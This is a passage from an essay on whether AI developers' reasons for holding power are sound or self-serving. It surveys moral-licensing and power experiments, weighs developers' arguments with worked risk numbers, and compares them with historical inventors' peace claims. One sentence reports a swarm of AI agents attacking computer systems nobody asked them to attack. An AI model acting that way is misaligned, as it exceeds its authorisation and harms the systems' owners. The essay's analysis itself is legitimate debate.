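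Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, also point out that the main results of the earlier version were statistically significant only with the "on behalf of" wording, which few real employers would use. In their own experiment, they got the opposite result. They hired workers to make market research calls and leave voicemails, without telling them that the researchers owned all the phone numbers and could see which calls were really made. Workers who had read about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls, out of five, than workers who hadn't. Reading about it made no difference to how many bonuses they falsely claimed.

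In *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) then tried a different task, in which workers filled in contact forms on websites that the researchers secretly ran. Messages about the employer's ethical or social values again reduced misconduct. The messages had little effect, though, when workers also knew that the employer might be checking on them, perhaps because the workers then felt distrusted.

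In *The Hidden Benefits of CSR*, Grieder, Kistler and Schmitz (2023) modelled their experiment on List and Momeni's but measured generosity instead of cheating. After 2,365 workers had finished looking up phone numbers, the researchers told some of them that the employer gave to an environmental charity. Each worker then received an extra dollar and could donate any part of it. Those who knew about the employer's giving donated 26 cents on average, compared with 21 cents for those who didn't. A second experiment with 1,156 people produced the same result. Other workers learned that their own work had helped a project to save energy. They found the work more meaningful but didn't give significantly more.

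That last group may be the closest match in these studies to AI company staff who believe their ordinary work benefits the world. This belief seems to have made people behave neither much better nor much worse. But their situation was very different from a founder's. They spent a few minutes on a job for a stranger, and it was obvious what would count as wrongdoing. A founder has done many of the good deeds herself, over years, and must decide how much power to keep.

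One result in the voicemail experiment is slightly more relevant because it concerns the workers' own good deeds. Workers who said they volunteered for charities misreported more calls, as licensing would predict. But the volunteering was self-reported, and workers who misreported calls may also have lied about volunteering.

### Power and judgment

Even a founder with no record of good deeds has power, and some psychologists believe that power itself makes people judge less carefully. In a typical experiment, participants write about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. The researchers then give them a task, assuming that the memory has briefly put them in a more powerful or less powerful frame of mind.

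The best-known of these tasks tests whether people take another person's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked participants to write about having or lacking power, then draw a capital E on their foreheads. A third of those who wrote about having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of those who wrote about lacking power. A founder knows her intentions, but her directors don't. If power has the same effect on founders, she may have trouble seeing why they want a rule that would restrain her if her intentions were bad.

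However, Many Labs 3, the large study that confirmed a small licensing effect, also repeated one of the experiments in that paper and found practically no effect of power on perspective-taking.

Power may also give people an illusion of control. In *Illusory Control* (2009), Nathanael Fast and colleagues offered participants money for correctly predicting the roll of a die, and let them choose whether to roll it themselves. Everyone who had written about having power chose to roll, compared with 58% of those who had written about lacking it. Rolling the die yourself doesn't improve your prediction, but it might be more fun. In ordinary life, powerful people do have more control than others, so a founder can reasonably believe that she controls her company's launches. But if she were equally confident of controlling how governments will use the company's models, or who will hold her shares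 in twenty years, she would be making the mistake that Fast and colleagues describe. The die experiment had only a few dozen participants and seems not to have been replicated on the scale of Many Labs 3.

The evidence that powerful people hold others to stricter standards than themselves has a more serious problem, because some of it comes from Diederik Stapel, who admitted in 2011 to inventing data. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), which he co-wrote with Joris Lammers and Adam Galinsky, reported that people who felt powerful condemned cheating more strongly than others did but cheated more themselves, and that this depended on their feeling entitled to their power. Journals eventually retracted 58 of Stapel's papers. This one does not appear to be among them, and his fraud elsewhere doesn't make its data false. But the claim needs support from researchers who never worked with him before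 anyone applies it to AI developers.

Burbano and Chiles cite a 2015 study by David Dubois and colleagues as evidence that feeling powerful makes people behave less ethically. But Galinsky was one of those colleagues, so the study doesn't provide independent support. Writing about power for a few minutes is also very different from running a company for ten years. Real power could have much larger effects than the experiments suggest because it lasts, or smaller effects because people get used to it. Field studies have a different problem, because people who rise to the top may have been unusually confident before they got there.

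### Safety work and pledges as credentials

Nobody appears to have measured moral licensing in AI developers. The only option is to compare their good deeds with those in the experiments, and some are more similar than others.

A safety team concerns the same subject as the decisions it might excuse, such as launching a risky model or keeping control of the company. The credentials account therefore predicts that having the team will make these decisions look better to the founder who hired it. But hiring the team is also a real and expensive deed, and the findings on such deeds suggest that she will act consistently and be more willing to pay for safety again.

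A pledge to give away wealth is different because the giver can enjoy having made it before parting with the money. Donnelly and colleagues list studies in which people who imagined or expected giving to charity cheated more, although most of the literature these studies belong to has replicated badly. The pledge by Amodei and his co-founders will cost them a great deal if they keep it, which could instead strengthen their commitment. Outsiders can't tell whether it has had either effect. In any case, the pledge concerns money, so it is little evidence of whether they should control the technology.

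A company's origins could also serve as a credential, even for people who had no part in them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and an employee who joined years later might still take this as a sign that the company can be trusted with power. In one study listed by Donnelly and colleagues, people showed licensing after a close friend had chosen a minority candidate. List and Momeni's "on behalf of" wording may have had a similar effect. Neither result is secure enough to show that employees treat their company's origins as a credential.

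Credentials may have more influence on outsiders. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Effron and Monin in which participants judged people who had behaved well and then done something questionable. The participants were more lenient when the later act was ambiguous, or when it was clearly wrong but unrelated to the earlier good deed. When it was clearly wrong and of the same kind as the good deed, they condemned it as hypocrisy. Directors and journalists may likewise ask fewer questions of a founder known for her safety work, at least until she does something plainly unsafe. If they ask fewer questions, she will hear fewer objections, and she may take their silence as confirmation that she is trustworthy.

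An AI company could test some of this on its own staff. It could ask a random half to write for ten minutes about the company's safety work and the other half to write about its offices, then ask everyone to rate a proposal to weaken outside oversight. Licensing predicts that those who wrote about safety would like the proposal more, while consistency predicts that they would like it less. Current evidence makes it hard to say which to expect, and the difference might well be too small to detect in a single company. The result could also depend on whether staff think colleagues will see their answers, so it would be worth testing both conditions.

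## The arguments developers give for holding the power

In their publications, frontier developers often justify building powerful AI by arguing that someone will build it anyway, that they are better than whoever else would build it, that only a leading company can influence the others, that AI spreads power to its users, and that their own control is temporary. All five arguments can be sound. But each depends on an estimate that outsiders can't easily check, such as how quickly a rival would catch up, and the developer usually benefits from a particular answer.

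### Someone will build it anyway

Amodei argued in January that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to talk them out of it. Altman had written something similar in a private email in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and inventors of earlier technologies had reasoned the same way long before that.

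Developers argue that if their company stays out, someone else will build the same thing at about the same time, so staying out prevents no harm and the company does nothing wrong by building. This counterfactual argument shows at most that building does no extra harm. It doesn't show that building does any good, and some objections don't depend on extra harm. A pickpocket may be right that someone else in the crowd would have taken the wallet, but he has still stolen it. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent, an objection that is just as strong if ten companies are doing it.

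The argument that a developer's absence would make no difference is strongest for a company that copies published methods a year after the leaders, because the world would look much the same without that company. It is weaker for the leading company. A founder who tells investors that her team is a year ahead of everyone else can't consistently make this argument to the public.

The argument that someone else would build the same system nearly as soon depends on how long the delay would be. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make them safe. If so, three months must be worth something too. A developer who ignores a three-month delay because the system would be built anyway may be leaving out the greatest harm of building it, the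 loss of time for safety work.

Developers also have some influence over what their rivals do. In January, Amodei thought slowing AI substantially was untenable, though he hoped that keeping advanced chips from China would give democracies a few years' lead, some of which they could use to be more careful. By September he was calling on the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all agreed with him within hours.

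Agreeing in public is easy, but it still suggests that these companies are racing partly because the others are. If three founders would each stop if the other two did, each can truthfully say that the others won't stop, and so none of them does. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei's January essay ended by affirming the race on just these grounds.

The best evidence against this argument would be rivals slowing down when one company does. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, which is a small test of whether rivals will. If its competitors use the time to catch up, Amodei's January view will look more plausible.

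### Better us than someone worse

Another argument is that if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it matters who does. In September, Amodei wrote that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026), Altman has also cast the race as one between democracies and authoritarians. Unlike the first argument, this one could show that building does some good. For it to succeed, the likely alternative must be worse, the company's entry into the race must make that alternative less likely to win, and the benefit must outweigh any harm the company does by racing.

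Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose the founder is deciding whether to start her company. She puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% if others lead and 6% if she leads. Her entry would also speed up the race, adding 1 percentage point to the risk whoever leads.

If she stays out, the risk is 10%. If she enters and this raises her chance of leading by 30 points, the risk falls by 1.2 points (30% of the 4-point difference) but rises by 1 point because the race is faster, a net decrease of 0.2 points. If entering raises her chance by only 20 points, the risk falls by 0.8 points and rises by 1, a net increase of 0.2 points. She breaks even at 25 points, which is the risk she adds divided by her advantage over the others.

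| Risk if others lead | Risk if the founder leads | Risk added by a faster race | Rise in her chance of leading needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 1 point | 25 points |
| 10% | 8% | 1 point | 50 points |
| 10% | 6% | 2 points | 50 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 100 points |

In the last row, her entry does no good even if it makes her certain to lead.

A small bias is enough to give the founder the wrong answer. Suppose a fair observer would put the risk under her leadership at 7% and the added risk from a faster race at 1.1 points. If entry raises her chance of leading by 30 points, it makes the world 0.2 points more dangerous. She would conclude that it makes the world 0.2 points safer if she lowered the first estimate by one point and the second by a tenth of a point, and nobody can measure either risk that precisely.

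The 6% is probably the number most exposed to wishful thinking, because it is her estimate of her own carefulness. Outsiders can partly check such estimates by comparing them across companies. Suppose five founders each believe that they are safer than the rest and that entering the race would raise their chance of leading it by 30 percentage points. Those chances add up to 150%, so some founders must be wrong. If none of them is safer than the companies already in the race, and each adds a percentage point of risk, the total risk rises from 10% to 15% while all five believe they have reduced it.

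It also matters whose place the founder takes. Suppose the 10% is the average for two rivals who are equally likely to lead, a careful one with a risk of 7% and a reckless one with a risk of 13%. Her entry makes the world 1.1 points safer if her 30 points come entirely from the reckless rival, but 0.7 points more dangerous if they come entirely from the careful one. A company known for safety could easily displace its most careful competitor, since the engineers and customers it attracts might otherwise have gone there.

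An American company that enters the race to beat China may mostly change which American company leads. To make an authoritarian victory much less likely, it has to achieve something that the existing American companies would not have. It could also make matters worse, because governments often see another country's defensive measures as a threat and respond in kind, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Thezvi supports keeping advanced chips from China but doubts that treating it so openly as an adversary will lead to good outcomes. He also thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. A Chinese developer could be just as sincere in making the "better us" argument about the United States.

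Some developers argue that they need the power for defence. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), who is OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other people's AI. For example, a model that is very good at breaking into computers can find the weak points in a hospital's network before an attacker does. He also warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He thinks no company has solved the problems of alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If he is right, the threat from worse actors is a reason to build good defences, but not to build everything as fast as possible.

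Several findings would weaken the case for a particular company holding this power. Independent testers might find that its models are no safer than its rivals'. The company might have hired most of its staff away from careful rivals. A country it was trying to stay ahead of might have sped up its own AI development in response.

### Only a company at the frontier has influence

Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned. Its leaders believed this was "the only way for us to be at the frontier of AI research", and so to influence the effects of AGI. He gives a similar reason for OpenAI's current work on AI that improves itself, but stresses that he doesn't think a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers as a whole.

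Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more detailed account of how such influence works, and calls it the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract good staff, which puts pressure on competitors. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes that Anthropic has in this way made the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

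In the founder's calculation, even a little influence on other companies would matter. When entering raised her chance of leading by 20 points, it made the world 0.2 points more dangerous. But if her example also reduces the risk under other companies' leadership by a quarter of a point, from 10% to 9.75%, she breaks even, and any further reduction makes the world safer. If she reduces that risk by more than one point, entry is worthwhile even if she never leads. This argument could justify a good company's entry when the original calculation was too pessimistic, but it could also excuse a bad company's entry, because the founder can always hope that she has had a quarter of a point of influence, and nobody can show that she hasn't.

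Amodei admits that there is a tension. He thinks the Race to the Top works to some extent for other companies but better for the leading one, and being ahead also speeds up the field. A developer tends to see her good influence more clearly than her bad. Recruits tell her which of her practices they admired, but a rival is unlikely to tell her that he cut two weeks of testing because of her last launch.

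The Race to the Top is most plausible for practices that are cheap, visible and attractive to recruits, and should work less well for expensive ones. In January, Amodei described filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons, and that account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users on some models. Some other companies have added similar filters, which supports the Race to the Top, but not all have. Amodei worries that companies could start removing them to save money, so he wants a law. If he is right, a leading company has limited influence even over a practice that costs a few percent, and it would presumably have more trouble persuading rivals to give up a product or a founder's votes.

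A better argument for being at the frontier is that some safety research requires frontier models. Pachocki notes that safety has often advanced along with AI generally. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble became possible only once models reasoned in writing. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to be useful for studying the dangers that matter now. But researchers don't have to build or own a frontier model to study it. Amodei's own September plan would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

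People outside the leading companies have had influence too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who turned to activism the same year. Legislators in California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to disclose their safety practices, and Anthropic supported both. Hinton owes some of his authority to his research, and perhaps Anthropic's support helped the laws to pass, so being at or near the frontier probably helps, but it is doubtful that only people there can have influence.

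A record of which practices spread, when, and with what downsides would be good evidence for or against the argument. It would count against the argument if rivals mostly adopted practices after a law or an accident and rarely after a competitor adopted them, or if a company's launches led its competitors to shorten their testing.

### AI gives power to its users

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that AI will reduce inequalities of power, because "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, likewise contrasts a future where a few people hold power with one where it is spread widely. The reasoning is that AI gives people new abilities, and when many people have them, no small group can easily dominate the rest. A company that sells AI to everyone would then be spreading power, even if it became very large by doing so.

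People do gain abilities from AI. A baker who uses ChatGPT to do her accounts and check her lease can do things she used to pay an accountant and a lawyer for. But so can more than a billion others, and OpenAI decides for all of them what the assistant costs, what it refuses to do and when it changes. The baker's power to run her bakery can grow at the same time as OpenAI's power over what bakers can do, so her gain doesn't show that the company's power is small or safe. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that ChatGPT was in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", and that even a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm across hundreds of millions of users.

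The argument is stronger when users can leave easily or run the model themselves. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026) that Anthropic was the only mainstream AI company not to sign a July letter in support of such models. Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia think the United States needs to embrace open-weight models or risk losing ground to competitors. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but has not released the weights of its frontier models.

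A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back, so it gives up control over the model and can't withdraw it if someone learns to make a weapon with it. Anthropic may therefore be withholding its models' weights out of caution, a wish for control, or both, and the same goes for OpenAI and its frontier models.

Relative power matters as well. If a tenant and her landlord both get an AI lawyer, she is better off than before, but she may still lose her flat if the landlord can afford a thousand. Pachocki expects that a few people with a large computer will be able to do work that once took thousands of experts, and he wants to prevent the extreme concentration of power that could result. That expectation is in tension with the hope that AI will spread power by itself.

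Developers have to guess whether their users are gaining power faster than they are, and they see their users' gains every day in grateful emails. Outsiders could look at how often people switch to a competitor, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of those it sells. If that lead grew, it would count against the claim that users are gaining power faster, even if the company had a good reason for it. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. That may well have been prudent, but it left Anthropic with an ability most of its users didn't have.

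SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) reports that Altman worried on a podcast that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI. According to 凤凰网, he also suggested that people who are very frightened of AI escaping human control might give up too much freedom for safety, and so bring about that concentration of power. In the site's view, he probably had Amodei in mind. The danger Altman describes may be real, but OpenAI has more than a billion users and Anthropic's reputation depends on caution, so each man worries most about the danger that his own company is better placed to address.

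### Our control is temporary

One argument, which developers tend to imply more than state, is that somebody has to manage a dangerous transition and that the company will give up its special position when the transition is over, so its power today is no lasting threat. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that the people at the forefront of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". In June he added, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and that both need checks. Pachocki wants to leave the future in humanity's hands.

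Temporary power can work. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months at most, and the limit held for centuries. Sulla and later Julius Caesar took the office without that limit. Each had an army by then, and the Senate could not make him accept an end date. The limit worked while someone other than the dictator set it and could enforce it.

Neither Amodei's statement about giving away power nor Pachocki's hope includes a date. Suppose the founder tells her board that she will convert her shares once AI is past its dangerous stage. She would decide when that is, and each new model may be more dangerous than the last. In November, Amodei called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He could be right, but if AI keeps improving, a developer could sincerely say the same every year. A developer who also believes that her rivals are worse has another reason to wait,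 because some rival will always look worse.

A developer who plans to give up power later is most open to wishful thinking when she estimates how willing she will be to do it. The plan requires no sacrifice now, but in five years giving up power may cost her a fortune, and people will have spent those years telling her how well she is doing.

Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That is a serious commitment if the company would recognize that point if it came, but it would be judging whether it should still exist in its current form. He reasonably objects to fixing rules too early, arguing that rigid safety requirements often turn out to cover the wrong things and that voluntary rules are easier to correct than laws. That flexibility is useful for a safety test, but a promise to give up power isn't worth much if the person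 who made it can revise it.

If a developer keeps changing its conditions for handing over power, or its founders gain votes while promising to give them up, that is evidence against the argument. The best evidence for it would be a step the company can't reverse, such as immediately giving an independent body the right to remove the founder, before anyone needs to use it.

### Is it marketing?

Many critics care less about whether these arguments are sound than about why developers make them. Developers may be sincere and correct. They may also pick whatever argument suits an audience, talk about danger to advertise their products, or seek rules that hurt their competitors. Several of these can be true at once.

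Critics who accuse AI developers of doom marketing say that frightening claims about AI make it sound impressive. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's "marketing department". Scientific American notes that Anthropic's call for a pause in June came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. Sceptics can see such announcements as a business strategy.

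Alexander has two good replies. The first is that people with nothing to sell are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result. The second is that Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented the worry to sell shares.

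The marketing theory also fits poorly with how people at AI companies think about publicity. In June, Amodei complained that people in the industry had started saying that AI needs "better marketing", and he rejected the idea because he thinks the public has good reason to worry. If his colleagues thought that talk of extinction was good publicity, they would presumably be asking for more of it. Such talk could still impress investors and business customers while putting off everyone else, so the theory could still be true, but the timing of a few announcements is weak support for it.

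However, Alexander's evidence is mostly about whether AI is dangerous. The belief that serves a developer's interests is that, since AI is dangerous, she should be the one to build it. Amodei's views in 2013 and the survey are weak evidence about that belief. Many people who shared his fears have drawn the opposite conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, probably giving up millions, because he thought it was gambling with people's lives. Even if those who stayed are sincere in their fears, their reasons for staying may still be motivated.

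Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes roughly this view. He believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks that the concern comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Going public is weak evidence of motive, since someone who sincerely believed that only a leading company has influence would want to raise money, and so would a cynic. A large sacrifice that did nothing for the company's reputation would be more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but because he says so publicly, those decisions may also have helped its reputation.

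Developers could also be choosing arguments to suit their audience. Officials might hear about China, users about what AI can do for them, and recruits about safety. All of these arguments could be true, and most people adjust what they say to their listeners. The practice becomes suspicious if the arguments contradict one another or don't match what the developer says in private. One small piece of evidence is a talk Altman gave to OpenAI's employees in October. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that one outcome he described was a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning the chips AI runs on. That is consistent with his public worries about concentration, though executives know that their talks to staff can leak.

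### Is it a bid for rules that hurt competitors?

Regulatory capture means that a company or industry shapes regulation to protect itself instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, accuses Amodei of seeking it through three policies. One would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, which Miller thinks would push out open-source developers. Another would impose compliance requirements that Anthropic can afford and a ten-person start-up can't. The third is export controls on chips.

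The part about the start-up is the weakest. Amodei's June proposal would require testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a ten-person company is unlikely to train one. He also notes that the California and New York laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But the rules could still hurt a mid-sized competitor that has to pay for the tests, and open-weight developers in particular, because a government can order Anthropic to switch off a model but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Hurting those developers would benefit Anthropic, but the inability to recall their models is a real safety problem, so the rule could still be justified.

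Miller objects that chip controls backfired by prompting China to build up its own chip industry. If so, the policy has failed, but that doesn't show that Amodei supports it for Anthropic's benefit, since strengthening Chinese competitors would be an odd way to protect an American company.

Karpf makes the same charge, but as someone who wants much tougher regulation. He thinks Amodei supports it only in forms that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to do the tests it already does. Anthropic does have less to lose from such a rule than its rivals, but a company that sincerely believed in testing would also start before the law required it and then ask the government to make others do the same. Campaigning for rules that cost Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity. One example is Lina Khan's suggestion, mentioned by Karpf, that the Federal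 Trade Commission hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause, which would be expensive for a company with many customers.

Anthropic hasn't always wanted more regulation. Thezvi criticises it for resisting modest proposals, including SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the bill. If Anthropic wanted regulation to burden its competitors, it might have supported the bill more strongly, although its behaviour is also consistent with wanting to avoid regulation itself.

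Knowing that a company wants to influence regulation doesn't settle what the regulation should be. Miller and Noah are suspicious of the same companies but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Miller fears rules that are too heavy for small companies. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

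### Critics have interests too

A profit motive isn't enough to refute an argument about whether AI is dangerous, because people on both sides can profit from their arguments, and AI can't be both safe and dangerous. Amodei runs an AI company and says that AI is very dangerous. LeCun, as Alexander points out, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Amodei's position can be good for business because it makes a careful company look necessary, and LeCun's can be because it makes regulation look unnecessary.

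Other participants have interests too. Nvidia supports open-weight models and sells the chips that run them. Karpf often dissects technology executives' manifestos, and in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he jokes that some readers had been wondering when he would yell about this one. A column concluding that Amodei was largely right might have disappointed them. Alexander has written about the dangers of AI for years, so he also has a reputation to protect. These stakes are much smaller than a founder's, but the students in the lawsuit experiments slanted their judgments with only a few dollars at stake. None of this shows that any of them is wrong.

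Motives matter when an argument depends on someone's word. Suppose a drug company says its new drug works. If it has published a well-run trial, readers can check the results, and the company's wish to sell the drug isn't a flaw in the trial. If it has published nothing and asks people to trust it, that wish is a good reason to doubt the claim.

Developers' arguments usually combine claims that anyone can check with claims that rest on the developer's word. Anyone can check that, with a risk of 10% under others and 6% under the founder, she needs more than a 25-point rise in her chance of leading. But the 6% is her own estimate, as are her estimates of how much she influences others and how willingly she will give up power later. Her motive is a reason to get those estimates from someone else, preferably someone who would gain from a different answer. If her competitors privately thought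 her company was safer than their own, that would be much better evidence for the 6% than anything she could publish. If her own safety staff privately put the risk at 9%, her board should ask them to explain the difference.

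## What earlier inventors said about the power they were creating

Long before AI, inventors of powerful technologies explained in letters, interviews and testimony why they thought their work would make the world safer. Readers can now compare what they expected with what happened. Some had a fortune at stake, and others mainly wanted to finish what they had started.

Failed promises of peace are easy to remember, so a collection of them can't show how often inventors are wrong. Guglielmo Marconi predicted in 1912 that radio would make war impossible, and people still quote him because a world war began two years later. People rarely quote his correct prediction that transatlantic messages would become much cheaper. A single case can still show how a capable person got from the evidence of the time to a convenient conclusion, as long as the quotation is genuine. Famous quotations tend to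 change as people repeat them, and many date from years after the invention, when the inventor had a reputation to protect.

### Weapons that were supposed to reduce war

Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked machine gun in 1862, during the American Civil War. He gave a humanitarian reason for the invention in a letter he wrote twelve years after the war ended, which American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* quotes. He recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis and the wounded, sick and dead come back. Most of the dead, he wrote, had died of disease. He reasoned that if a gun let one man do the work of a hundred, armies could be much smaller and fewer men would fall ill.

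Gatling was right about disease, but a general who acquires a gun that does the work of a hundred men can keep the hundred men as well. In 1865 he had compared his invention to the mechanical reaper, according to American Heritage's *1862 One Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago* (1987). A reaper does reduce the number of farmhands, but an army has an enemy who can buy the same gun, and Gatling was offering his to foreign governments and even to the Confederacy.

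His company made different arguments to other customers. In August 1877, at about the time of the humanitarian letter, it wrote to the president of a railroad that had just been through a violent strike. The company wrote that one Gatling "can clear a street or track, and keep it clear" (transcribed by Harry's Place, 2013). Two years later, a single British Gatling killed 473 Zulus in a few minutes. By 1914, European armies had both millions of men and automatic machine guns.

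Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, "Perhaps my factories will put an end to war even sooner than your Congresses." He thought civilised nations would disband their troops once two armies could annihilate each other in a second. The Nobel Peace Center gives the quote as a line from a letter, which Andrews, writing for History.com, dates to 1890. But Suttner remembered it as conversation in Zurich in 1892, and Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, also places it there. The setting matters because, in Suttner's account, Nobel was answering a remark about his own business, that dynamite factories were perhaps more profitable than silk mills, and less innocent.

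Dynamite was mostly for building canals and tunnels. But in 1887 Alfred Nobel applied for a patent on ballistite, a powerful and nearly smokeless gunpowder, and in 1894 he bought the Bofors gun factory in Sweden. He despised other arms makers and hoped that a new Mephisto would "enrich hell with these evildoers". Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother, thinks Alfred saw his own motives as an inventor's and therefore different from theirs, which looks a lot like the bias blind spot.

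The Cold War offers some support for Nobel's theory. The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other within hours and never fought directly, although neither disbanded its army and historians disagree about how much nuclear weapons helped prevent war. But the theory applied only to weapons that could annihilate an army at once. Ballistite made guns more effective but was far less destructive than that, so even if Nobel was right about deterrence, he had little reason to think his own factories were making peace more likely. He also supported less convenient ideas, including joint military action by all states against any aggressor. Peter Nobel finds no evidence for the popular story that Alfred founded the peace prize out of guilt.

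### Radio and the aeroplane

*Marconi's Plans for the World* (Narodny, 1912) quotes Marconi as saying that the wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous." The remark is authentic, at least as the interviewer reported it. Marconi gave no further argument. He was imagining a future in which governments transmitted heat, light and power through the air, and later in the interview he listed "military purposes" among the possible uses.

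Marconi had a large commercial interest in making people enthusiastic about wireless. He told Narodny that investors had put about $400 million into cables, which his system would make worthless, and that he could send a word for two or three cents instead of twenty-five. Anyone could check those prices against his equipment and bills, but not his claim about war. *Signor Marconi's Magic Box* (Weightman, 2003) records that he had demonstrated his system to observers from the Italian navy in 1897, which was evidence against that claim. By 1917 he was a senator explaining Italy's part in the war to Americans in Sunday Magazine's *Marconi on the War Needs and Ideals of Italy* (1917). In *Device to Supplant News Tickers* (1920), he wrote that the authorities had commandeered all new wireless inventions since 1914.

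In a June 1917 letter, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Forward and Back* (2015), Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother Wilbur had expected the aeroplane to make further wars "practically impossible". They reasoned that pilots would see an attack coming, and that no country would start a war against an equal if it could win only by wearing the other side out. He cited medals from a French peace society as evidence that others had believed it too.

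However, Orville was recalling what he had thought more than a decade earlier, and the brothers' letters from that time are about selling the machine. In January 1905, they described it to their congressman, hoping to interest the government (Wright and Wright, 1905). The War Department thought the letter was from a crank, according to *The First Airplane Offer* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002). By May, Wilbur was telling his friend Octave Chanute about their formal proposition to the British government (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). Chanute congratulated them on having a machine ready "for use in war at once" (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, 1905). These letters don't prove that Orville's memory was wrong, because the brothers were offering the aeroplane partly for scouting, which was supposed to prevent surprise attacks.

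Scouts in aeroplanes did make surprise attacks harder, but governments went to war anyway and fought a four-year war of attrition. In April 1917 Orville Wright still told Harper's that the aeroplane would tend to make war impossible, as HistoryNet reports. By July he was predicting that 10,000 American aeroplanes would end the war in ten weeks, according to Sunday Magazine's *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Airplanes Would End the War Within Ten Weeks* (1917). He had gone from thinking that aeroplanes would prevent wars to thinking that they would win one, and both beliefs were reasons to build more of them.

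### The Manhattan Project after the German bomb

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had a better reason for their work than any of these inventors. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many physicists who joined the American programme, the Manhattan Project, including some who had fled Hitler, feared that he would get a bomb first.

That reason weakened long before the bomb worked. British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany wasn't going to get one, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but they seem to have done little to alert their American colleagues. By the start of December 1944, an American intelligence mission had convinced General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, of this too. Stan Norris notes in a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves tried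 to limit who knew, to keep the scientists working.

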